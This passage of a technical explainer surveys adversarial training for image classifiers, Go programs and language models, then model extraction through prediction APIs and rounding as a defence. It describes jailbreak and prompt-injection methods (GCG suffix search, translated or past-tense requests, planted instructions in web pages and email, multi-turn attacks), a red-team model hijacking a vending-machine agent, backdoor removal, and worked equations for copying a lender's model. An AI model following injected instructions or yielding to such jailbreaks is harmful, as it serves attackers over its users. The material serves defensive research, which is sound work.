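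Attackers can also combine changes. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who uses part of the budget for a rotation and the rest for max-norm noise. Against the network trained on both, this attacker cut accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing max-norm with sum-norm changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. The theoretical explanation is that neural networks are roughly linear close to an image, and for a linear classifier, splitting a budget between two norms never does more damage than using it all on the more harmful one, though this rule doesn't hold for rotations.

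### Training against several norms at once

Developers who want a network to resist several norms have to decide which altered images to train on. They measure the result by union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every norm tested. The main methods are these:

- **MAX** creates an adversarial example under each norm and trains on the one with the highest loss.
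- **AVG** trains on all of them and averages the losses.
- **MSD** runs a single search that tries a step under each norm every time and keeps the most damaging one.
- **SAT** picks one norm at random for each example, which makes it about as cheap as ordinary adversarial training. **E-AT** does the same but chooses only between the max norm and the sum norm.
- **RAMP** trains on the worse of two norms, those whose budgets allow the largest range of changes. For images that the network still classifies correctly under the max norm, it also penalises any difference between the scores for the max-norm and sum-norm versions. Jiang and Singh added this penalty because a single pass of sum-norm training was enough to destroy much of a network's max-norm robustness.

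RAMP also uses ordinary training. After each pass through the data, it compares how ordinary and adversarial training would change each layer, and uses the ordinary change only in layers where the two changes point in a similar direction.

Jiang and Singh compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a small network, using AutoAttack and budgets of 8/255 for the max norm, 0.5 for the Euclidean norm and 12 for the sum norm:

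| Method | Clean accuracy | Max norm | Euclidean | Sum norm | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

The methods that train on the worst case have higher union accuracy and lower clean accuracy. RAMP's lead over MAX is within the variation between runs, but RAMP takes less computation. A network of the same size trained only on the max norm has 47.4% max-norm accuracy, so at this size protecting against the other norms as well lowers max-norm accuracy only slightly.

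Making a network robust to several norms at once lowers its accuracy under max-norm attacks more when the network is large. Jiang and Singh got their best CIFAR-10 union accuracy, 53.3%, by fine-tuning a large network that its developers had trained on the max norm with extra data. RobustBench lists that network at 65.87% under max-norm attacks, and fine-tuning lowered this to 54.7%. On ImageNet, their best union accuracy was 29.1%, with 66.0% clean accuracy.

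Training on several norms also helps a little against other kinds of change. In the test that included fog and snow, RAMP had 26.1% accuracy against the worst of the six attacks, compared with 19.1% for max-norm training.

Progress since then has been modest. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's parameters, and reports that combining it with RAMP gives the best union accuracy so far at two other sets of budgets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) chooses among several expert networks for each image. It reached 18.23% union accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 35.84%. An attacker who can choose the norm therefore still defeats it on more than four in five CIFAR-100 images.

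### More ordinary data instead of adversarial training

Developers can't list every change an attacker might make, so they might prefer to train on far more ordinary images and hope that general competence brings robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered ImageNet pictures in six ways:

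- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness;
- semi-transparent geometric patterns, similar to those on some CAPTCHAs;
- a more flexible family of such patterns, with adjustable shapes, density and colours;
- objects cut out and pasted onto black or noisy backgrounds;
- common corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather;
- paintings, sketches, embroidery and other artistic versions of the same objects.

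For each model they measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model got wrong after the change, and averaged it over the six categories. The fitted trend was

success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images),

in percentage points. Ten times as much data therefore lowers the success rate by about three points. Going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion lowers it from about 36% to 23%.

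Even that overstates the effect of data, because developers usually train larger models on larger datasets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times as much data lowered the attack success rate by only 0.46 percentage points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 12.53. On this estimate, the whole range of dataset sizes accounts for a difference of about two points. The quality of the data seems to matter more. Attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from 142 million carefully selected images. Two models that learned from about 155 times as many images did nearly as well.

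The trend also suggests that reaching zero is unlikely. Extrapolating from it, Zimmerli and colleagues estimate that models would need about 263 trillion images, or 7.65 quadrillion if the images came from web crawls. A straight line fitted to 36 models is a poor basis for estimating such large quantities, but it does show that more data alone won't be enough.

These tests are also much easier than the ones that adversarially trained networks face, because the patterns and colour shifts were fixed or random rather than optimised to fool the model on each image. Zimmerli's team did not run any gradient-based attacks, which usually reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Salvatore and colleagues note that CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial examples despite its very large training set. More ordinary data is therefore a reasonable defence against bad weather and odd camera settings, but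 it can't replace adversarial training when an attacker is optimising against the model.

Training on the actual attack worked much better. Zimmerli's team fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard mid-sized network, for three passes through ImageNet with a pattern overlaid on half of the images. They then tested it on ten easy classes with a pattern that was denser and twice as opaque as the one used in training. The original network's accuracy had fallen from 99.9% to 26.2%, while the fine-tuned one scored 87.2%. People stayed above 93%. The protection carried over to patterns with other shapes and rotations, but not to colours absent from the training patterns.

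### Go, where the defenders knew the weakness

Image classifiers may generalise badly to new attacks because they aren't good enough at their task. Go can be used to test this, since the best Go programs are far stronger than any human. Attackers in Go are also restricted to legal moves, and a program doesn't have to give up ordinary playing strength to become robust.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker, a neural network, gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a smaller group and then captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. The attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, but otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. A human expert learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

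In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this known weakness. For each defence, they froze the defended program and trained a new attacker against it. The attacker could query the program's network on any position but could not see its parameters.

1. **Training on known positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-written positions containing the ring.
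2. **Repeated rounds.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the current attacker, trained a new attacker against the result, and did this nine times. In each round, 18% of the program's training games were against the attacker.
3. **A different network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small overlapping regions, with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the blind spot.

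The results depend on how far the program searches ahead, which Tseng and colleagues measure in visits per move. They put the threshold for superhuman play at about 64 visits.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (2022) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Known positions (December 2023) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
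| More known positions (May 2024) | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Training against known attacks worked against those attacks. The program trained on known positions never lost to the original attacker, and in the repeated rounds each new version soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on. But adapting the original attacker to the program trained on known positions raised the attacker's win rate from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence. The gift attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, took 6% as much computation as the defence and did not use the ring.

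The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that the new ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 program fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 visits. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from that attack and the gift attack to its training. Three months later, a further variant beat the updated program in 56% of games, even at 65,536 visits.

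Most of the successful attacks varied the size of the ring or the group of stones inside it. People found the variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is part of the cause, because a program that plays only against itself rarely meets such positions. They think a large enough collection of attacks might still solve the problem, but it would be difficult to produce, because finding attacks in the repeated rounds took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

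### Malware and spam

Attackers trying to evade malware and spam detectors have even more freedom than a Go player. A malicious program has to keep working and a spam message has to stay readable, but neither has to resemble its earlier version. An attacker can therefore rewrite most of a file or message, which exceeds any small norm budget. Developers could include such rewrites in the set *S* of the min-max objective, which doesn't require changes to be small, but they would then need a search that covers the rewrites attackers actually use.

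The experiments with images and Go suggest that adversarial training would stop the evasions developers already know about, along with some close variants. They give little reason to expect it to stop new ones, especially if attackers can test their files or messages against the detector before sending them. The Go attackers needed only queries to find new weaknesses. A detector's robust accuracy on the rewrites it trained on would therefore be a weak predictor of how well it catches next month's spam. Developers would learn more by testing on kinds of evasion they had left out of training.

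These are inferences from other fields. Tseng and colleagues attacked a frozen program, but the operator of a spam filter can collect new evasions and retrain within days, so an attacker who spent weeks finding a weakness might have only a short time to use it. Retraining helps less against malware, because a single undetected file can do its damage before anyone has labelled it.

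## Adversarial training of language models

Attackers of language models can rewrite a whole message, as spammers can. To train a model against them, developers have to adapt the min-max objective to text, starting with the inner search. In an image, an attacker can follow the gradient by changing pixel values slightly. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes to add to a request. The best-known automated search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest replacements and then tests them by running the model. Finding one suffix takes 500 rounds of 512 trials, or 256,000 runs of the model, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

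Developers also have no agreed norm for measuring how close two prompts are. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while translating the sentence changes every token but keeps the meaning. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that models still comply with harmful requests that have merely been translated or put into the past tense. A budget that counted changed tokens would leave out such attacks.

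Attacks on language models also cause different harm from attacks on image classifiers. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answthat the developers have forbidden, such as help with a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page or email, and the model follows them instead of the user's. An image classifier should give an altered photograph its original label, while a language model should avoid the harmful output whatever prompt the attacker finds, so the attacker in training usually aims at one particular bad answer.

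### Training on prompts found by search

In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, which trains a model on suffixes found by GCG. Earlier and simpler attempts at adversarial training had failed. Each training example contains a harmful request *x*, a refusal *r* and a harmful answer *h*. The search looks for the alteration δ that makes *h* most likely, and the developers then change the model's parameters to minimise the average of

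−ln *p*(*r* | *x* + δ) + ln *p*(*h* | *x* + δ) − ln *p*(*a* | *q*),

where *q* is an ordinary question and *a* a good answer to it. The first term pulls the model towards refusing, the second pushes it away from the harmful answer, and the third keeps it useful. Suppose that under attack a model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.5. The first two terms add up to 1.609 − 0.693, or 0.916. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, the sum falls to −4.5. Without the third term, a model could do very well by refusing everything.

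Running a full search for every example would take too much computation, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. At each training step it improves eight of them with five rounds of GCG, and every 50 steps it refreshes a fifth of the pool. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model of the same size. The improvement was smaller for attacks that didn't resemble GCG. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, still succeeded 40% of the time in tests reported in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024).

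Xhonneux's team also found that the R2D2 model had partly learned to refuse requests because of their phrasing. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered when asked politely, and it also answered polite harmful requests. Standard ability tests didn't detect this because they usually don't put questions in the chat format used for real users' messages.

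### Continuous changes to embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues train models against attacks that change these embeddings instead of the tokens. Each attack uses ten gradient steps, much as PGD does for images, to find a small change to every embedding in the prompt, within a limit on Euclidean distance. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, so nobody could type the resulting prompt. They assume that a model trained to resist these changes will also resist prompts that people can type.

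The method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises the same three terms as R2D2 with the new kind of δ. Because the second term can fall without limit, the team sets thresholds beyond which further progress on the first two terms hardly counts. They also tested a variant, CAPO, that needs no ordinary questions. It compares the trained model with the original and minimises

(*m* − 1/(2β))²,

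where *m* is how much further the trained model, under attack, favours the refusal over the harmful answer than the original model does without an attack. (Both preferences are differences of log probabilities.) A smaller β demands a bigger shift towards refusal, which made models more robust and less useful. Since the loss also rises if *m* overshoots its target, the model has no reason to keep drifting away from the original.

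Xhonneux and colleagues' method finds an adversarial example in 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. They calculate that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as many passes over a whole training run. On the same chip, one update took 3.2 seconds with their method and 26 minutes with R2D2.

Training against embedding attacks made models more resistant to the attacks tested. PAIR's success rate was 10%, compared with 40% on the same type of model trained with R2D2. The CAPO version of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, resisted every attempt by GCG, PAIR and a third automated attack. The same training without the embedding attack gave no improvement, so the gain came from the attack rather than the extra refusal training. But there were only 40 test requests, and a model that blocks all 40 could still have a true failure rate of about 7%. PAIR also remained highly successful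 against two of the CAT models.

### Changes to internal activations

Attackers in training can also interfere deeper in the network. In latent adversarial training, developers change the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next while the model reads the prompt. If *f* stands for the layers up to some point and *g* for the rest, the objective is

min over θ of Σ *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *r*),

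where δ is the change within the budget that minimises *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *h*). The attacker pushes the model towards the harmful answer *h* from the inside, and the developers train it to give the refusal *r* anyway. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reasoned that a model represents ideas more abstractly in its middle layers than in its input, so one change there might stand in for many different wordings. Older versions of the method only pushed the model away from the good answer. That worked about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

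Sheshadri's team changed the activations at four layers, with a separate Euclidean budget for each, and combined this with the embedding method. On Llama 3 8B, a later Meta model, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%. Refusal training without an attacker had raised PAIR's rate to 14.3%. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests. On an older model, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2. It used about 36 times fewer processor hours, which is probably a better measure of the difference in cost.

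They used the same technique to remove backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Hubinger and colleagues had found that ordinary adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor instead of removing it. The latent method weakened backdoors even when the developers didn't know the trigger.

### Requests that the training set leaves out

All these methods strengthen the model around a fixed list of harmful requests, and Hu's team argue that the list is now the weak point. A careful search around each request does nothing for a request that resembles none of them. To widen the list, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text instead of only continuing it. They gave it a harmful answer and had it write prompts that might plausibly lead to that answer. From 1,000 such prompts per topic they kept the 16 that worked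 best, and then applied continuous adversarial training to them. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), minimises

E[ max over δ of ( ln *p*(*h* | *x* + δ) − ln *p*(*r* | *x* + δ) ) ] + λ · KL,

where the average runs over the generated prompts. The KL term is the divergence between the original and trained models' predictions on ordinary conversations. They dropped the budget on δ altogether and limited only the number of search steps.

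They then attacked several versions of Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. *MixAT* (Dékány and colleagues, 2025), one of the competing methods, combines token-level and embedding attacks during training. The last two columns give the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered (XSTest) and its MMLU score.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
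|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

The older methods appear to resist the attacks of their own time well, but an attack published in 2025 succeeded against each of them on at least three-quarters of the requests. DAT did much better, and better still on Qwen2.5 14B, a larger Chinese model, where at least one attack worked on 18% of requests. The comparison overstates DAT's lead, though, because the strongest attack in the test writes its prompts by the same method that supplied DAT's training data.

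Adversarial training hardly affected the models' general knowledge, but every trained model refused about 20 percentage points more of the harmless requests than the original did. Qwen answered 74.8% of them before training, 46.4% after DAT and 38.8% after MixAT. Sheshadri's team had seen almost no extra refusals, but they used an easier set of questions, all of which the original model answered. A company running a medical or legal assistant would notice the extra refusals much sooner than a small change on MMLU.

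### Training against hijacked instructions

Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models that read email, browse the web and run commands for a user. Refusing is not enough here, because the agent should ignore the planted instruction and still finish the user's task. Developers insert injected text into the agent's input and train on the result in one of four main ways, which *PIPETTE* (2026) sets out:

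- **Supervised training** minimises −ln *p* of the correct answer to the user's request, given the contaminated input. StruQ works this way.
- **Preference training** raises the probability of the answer that serves the user relative to the hijacked one. SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign use it.
- **Distillation** reduces the difference between the agent's behaviour on the contaminated input and that of a teacher model that sees the clean one.
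- **Reinforcement learning** lets the agent attempt the whole task and rewards it for finishing without carrying out the injected instruction.

The source of the injections used in training matters at least as much as the training objective. Nasr and colleagues attacked three defences whose developers had trained them on attacks prepared in advance. Meta-SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, but the rate was 96% against an automated search that adjusted its prompts to the model's responses. StruQ failed in every case they tried, as did Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts on a harmful answer. Nasr and colleagues conclude that, as with image models, training gives real robustness only when developers optimise the attacks inside the training loop, and then only against attacks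 of that kind.

OpenAI has since put the attacker into the loop on a very large scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacking model that trains against several defending models at once. One round goes like this:

1. The system picks a task, a defending model, a place where outside text enters the task, and a goal such as leaking a password.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it as often as it likes within its limits, and submits one version.
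3. Automatic checks give it no reward if the attack changes anything a real outsider couldn't reach.
4. The defender carries on with its task, with the submitted attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

With a single defender, GPT-Red tended to settle on one trick, so the team added more defenders with different weaknesses. The whole run used about as much computation as the final training stage of OpenAI's recent main models. In a test outside its training, GPT-Red got an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

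OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on a set of GPT-Red's attacks. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. The model also resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had no such training. In tests using attacks and types of task that OpenAI held back from training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Wallace and colleagues note that noise in the grading keeps any model from a perfect score, and that robustness "remains far from solved".

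These tests are harder than most published ones, since the attacker could query the model and revise its attacks. But unlike the new attackers in the Go experiments, GPT-Red had trained only against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack from the competition's human entrants, though they had written those attacks against older models and couldn't adjust them.

A comparison in *PIPETTE* suggests that the variety of attacks matters more than their number. Researchers retrained the small model Qwen3-4B separately on the output of two automated attack tools, one of which had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. Three of the four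 set-ups showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the larger collection containing thousands of rewordings of a few tricks, so they built a tool that earns extra reward for a technique it hasn't used before.

Their retrained agents also learned to check whether each action served the user's request. Standard training can teach an agent to give up whenever it sees something suspicious, which stops the user's work along with the attack. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of clean tasks, up from 61.86%. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who revised their attacks over about 250 tries still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. *CoER* (2026) goes further than a growing collection of attacks by training its defender against past attackers as well as the current one, so that it doesn't forget old attacks while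 learning new ones.

### What attackers can still do

The main argument for adversarial training is that it makes attacks harder to find. Copying a known attack from the internet now rarely works against a well-trained model, so attackers have to spend time, queries or money on finding a new one. This protects less when attackers get many tries. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 87% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks resist nearly every attack, but an attacker who emails the same hidden instruction to 10,000 people's assistants needs only a few of them to follow it.

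*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three released Anthropic models with automated jailbreaks, using 7,826 harmful requests and counting an attack as successful only if at least four of five judging models agreed. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, 5.76% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against the newer Fable 5, and 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Disguising requests in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The results show that a new version can be easier to jailbreak than the last, but they reflect everything Anthropic did to the models, not just adversarial training.

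Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. This is compatible with the 8.19%, because most successful jailbreaks fall well short of critical. Anthropic also reports that the earlier Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the testing company Gray Swan, but was otherwise about as vulnerable to prompt injection as Opus 4.8.

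Longer conversations are harder to defend. VentureBeat reports that in tests by the security firm Promptfoo, jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% over several turns. GPT-5.2 was the first OpenAI model whose training included attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. Wallace and colleagues say that even GPT-Red has been trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks than on prompt injection.

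Human attackers are also a threat. Nasr's team ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together broke every scenario on a selection of the defences, while the automated search broke 69%. GPT-Red has since beaten human attackers on the scenarios from another competition, so people may no longer be the stronger attackers. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

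Because training leaves gaps, operators combine it with other defences, such as a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs and outputs. Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four classifiers they tested more than 90% of the time, though they still recommend classifiers against unsophisticated attackers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes combining model training with testing, classifiers, limits on its interface and investigations of suspicious customers to stop attackers from extracting the model's hidden reasoning. In an internal test with a strong automated attacker, the success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training.

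## Rounding against extraction by solving equations

Rounding should work best against attacks that need precise scores. The simplest of these treats each score as an equation whose unknowns are the model's parameters. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used it to copy logistic regressions on Amazon's service, and a different attack to copy decision trees on BigML's. Both services let customers train models online and query them for a fee. The team also tested how well rounding stops the two attacks.

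### Turning scores into parameters

The attack is easiest against logistic regression, a two-class model that computes a weighted sum of its features, as a linear classifier does, and converts the sum into a probability. The attacker can reverse the conversion. If the model reports a score *p*, the log of the odds is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

The attacker chose the features *x* and received *p*, so the only unknowns are the weights and the constant *b*, called the bias. Each query gives one linear equation. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others.

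Suppose a lender's model uses one feature, an applicant's debt divided by income, to predict whether the applicant will default. The weight is 2 and the bias is −1, so the score passes 0.5 at a ratio of 0.5, and the lender refuses anyone above that. A rival queries the ratios 0 and 1.2 and gets the scores 0.26894142 and 0.80218389, whose log-odds are −1 and 1.4. At a ratio of 0 the weight has no effect, so the bias is −1, and the weight is (1.4 + 1) / 1.2, or 2. The rival has copied the model with two queries, and would need only two however many loans the lender used to train it.

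Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions they had trained on public datasets. The attack took 41 queries on average and never more than 113. The copies gave the same label as the target on every tested input, and their probabilities differed from the target's by less than 10⁻⁹. At Google's prices, each attack would have cost less than ten cents.

With more than two classes, each query returns several scores. Tramèr's team numerically adjusted each copy's parameters until its scores matched the target's, using one query per parameter, or 260 queries on average. An attacker could use fewer queries on a softmax model, because the logarithm of the ratio of two scores is still linear in the features. A model with 64 features and ten classes has 650 parameters, but 65 queries would in principle be enough.

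The same fitting method works on small neural networks, though it takes more queries. On a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters, the copy's labels matched the target's on 98.17% of test inputs after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125.

The attacks on the two commercial services all produced copies that matched the target on every tested input:

| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Seconds |
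|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records (income) | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak preferences | 4,013 | 2,088 |

Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so copying the two models hosted there cost 7 and 15 cents. Copying the census model took extra queries because Amazon sorted each numeric feature into bins before applying the weights. The attackers first had to find the edges of the bins by changing a feature until the score jumped. They had trained all the target models in their own accounts.

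Copying a model can also reduce the number of queries that other attacks need. An earlier attack could reconstruct a recognisable face from a face recognition model with about 20,600 queries, or roughly 800,000 for all 40 people in the training set. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy without querying the original again.

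### Finding the branches of a decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether debt exceeds 40% of income, and each sequence of answers ends at a leaf that holds a label and a score. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score, so there are no equations to solve. The attacker uses the label and score to recognise the leaf instead:

1. Query a random input and record the label and score.
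2. Change one feature and leave the rest alone. Suppose a size of 50 gives one score, while sizes of 0 and 100 give two others. The tree must split on size at least once on each side of 50.
3. Repeatedly halve the interval to find each threshold, for example 40 and 60.
4. Do the same for the other features, then query an input beyond each threshold to reach new leaves, and continue until no new leaves turn up.

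BigML made this easier by accepting queries with missing features. When a query lacked the feature needed at a node, the service returned the score for that node. Attackers could therefore start with an empty query and work down from the top of the tree. For a tree with 318 leaves, this cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

Two leaves with the same label and score look like one leaf to an attacker, who can miss the split between them. The steak survey tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. Without incomplete queries, the copy matched the target on 92.45% of test inputs. With incomplete queries, it matched on every test input, because BigML also listed the features that the tree had used, so the attackers knew where to look for splits.

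### How rounding distorts the equations

If the lender in the first example rounds its scores, the rival solves the same equations with slightly wrong numbers:

| Decimal places | Score at 0 | Score at 1.2 | Weight | Bias | Refuses above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.26894142 | 0.80218389 | 2.000 | −1.000 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 0.802 | 1.999 | −1.000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 1.984 | −0.995 | 0.501 |
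| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.861 | −0.847 | 0.455 |

If the lender rounds its confidence scores to two decimals, the copy differs from the lender's model only for applicants with a ratio between 0.500 and 0.501. At one decimal, the copy refuses everyone with a ratio between 0.455 and 0.5, whom the lender would accept.

An error in the score shifts the log-odds by approximately

error / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

Rounding 0.26894 up to 0.27 introduces an error of 0.00106. By the formula, this shifts the log-odds by 0.0054, which matches the change in the bias from −1 to −0.995. For a given error, the shift is smallest at a score of 0.5, where it is four times the error, and grows to about 100 times the error at a score of 0.99. Rounding to two decimals changes a score by at most 0.005, so the log-odds can be off by 0.02 at a score of 0.5 and by about 0.5 at 0.99.

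The attacker will therefore avoid inputs with scores close to 0 or 1. Scores close to 0.5 aren't ideal either, because the two inputs are then close together and a small rounding error changes the slope between them a lot. With two queries, the best scores are about 0.18 and 0.82. If scores are rounded to two decimals, the estimated weight is then within about 2% of the true value.

More queries reduce the error further, but only if the inputs differ, because the same input always gets the same rounded score. This gives rounding an advantage over adding random noise to the scores, which *Caliber* (2026) proposes as a defence. An attacker can average out such noise by repeating each query, although this multiplies the number of queries.

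Rounding raises some scores and lowers others, so an attacker who sends far more than *d* + 1 queries and fits the best straight line through the log-odds averages out most of the error. The typical error falls with the square root of the number of queries, so a hundred times as many queries restore about one lost digit.

The attacker can do better by treating each rounded score as a range. A score of 0.27 means the true score lies between 0.265 and 0.275, which puts the lender's bias between −1.020 and −0.969. Each further answer gives another range, and the attacker keeps only the parameters that fit all of them. Powell and Whitehouse (2014) proved in *Error bounds for consistent reconstruction* that the typical error of this method falls in inverse proportion to the number of measurements, so ten times as many queries restore one decimal digit. Their proof treats rounding errors as random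 and independent, which is a reasonable approximation when the queries vary and the rounding step is small. Equivalently, *Quantization and Compressive Sensing* (2014) reports that doubling the measurements recovers one bit with ranges, compared with half a bit by averaging.

Both methods use queries fixed in advance. If the attacker can choose each query after seeing the last answer, rounding offers even less protection, because the attacker can search for the exact point where the rounded score changes. Suppose the lender rounds scores to one decimal. Between the ratios 0 and 1.2, the rounded score changes from 0.3 to 0.4 where the true score is 0.35, and from 0.7 to 0.8 where it is 0.75. The log-odds at these two points are −0.619 and 1.099, whatever the model. The attacker can locate each point to within 0.0006 with ten queries, halving the interval each time. Including the two original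 queries, the attack takes 22 queries and estimates the weight at between 1.997 and 2.003. This is more accurate than the two-query attack was with two decimals.

For a model with 100 features, this attack would take roughly 1,000 queries, or ten cents at Amazon's price, and each extra digit of precision would take three or four more queries per parameter. It requires a service that accepts any value for a feature. If the features are categories, such as an applicant's occupation, the attacker can't change them in small steps and has to combine many different inputs instead.

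### Decimal places and significant digits

An operator who decides to return "two digits" could mean two decimal places or two significant digits, which count from the first digit that isn't zero. The two are the same for scores between 0.1 and 0.99 but very different for small ones. The pistol photograph's scores illustrate this:

| | Eight decimals | Two decimals | Two significant digits |
|---|---|---|---|
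| Firearm | 0.91374218 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Knife | 0.05210943 | 0.05 | 0.052 |
| Toy | 0.02817766 | 0.03 | 0.028 |
| Anything else | 0.00597073 | 0.01 | 0.0060 |
| Log ratio, firearm to knife | 2.864 | 2.901 | 2.862 |
| Log ratio, firearm to anything else | 5.031 | 4.511 | 5.022 |

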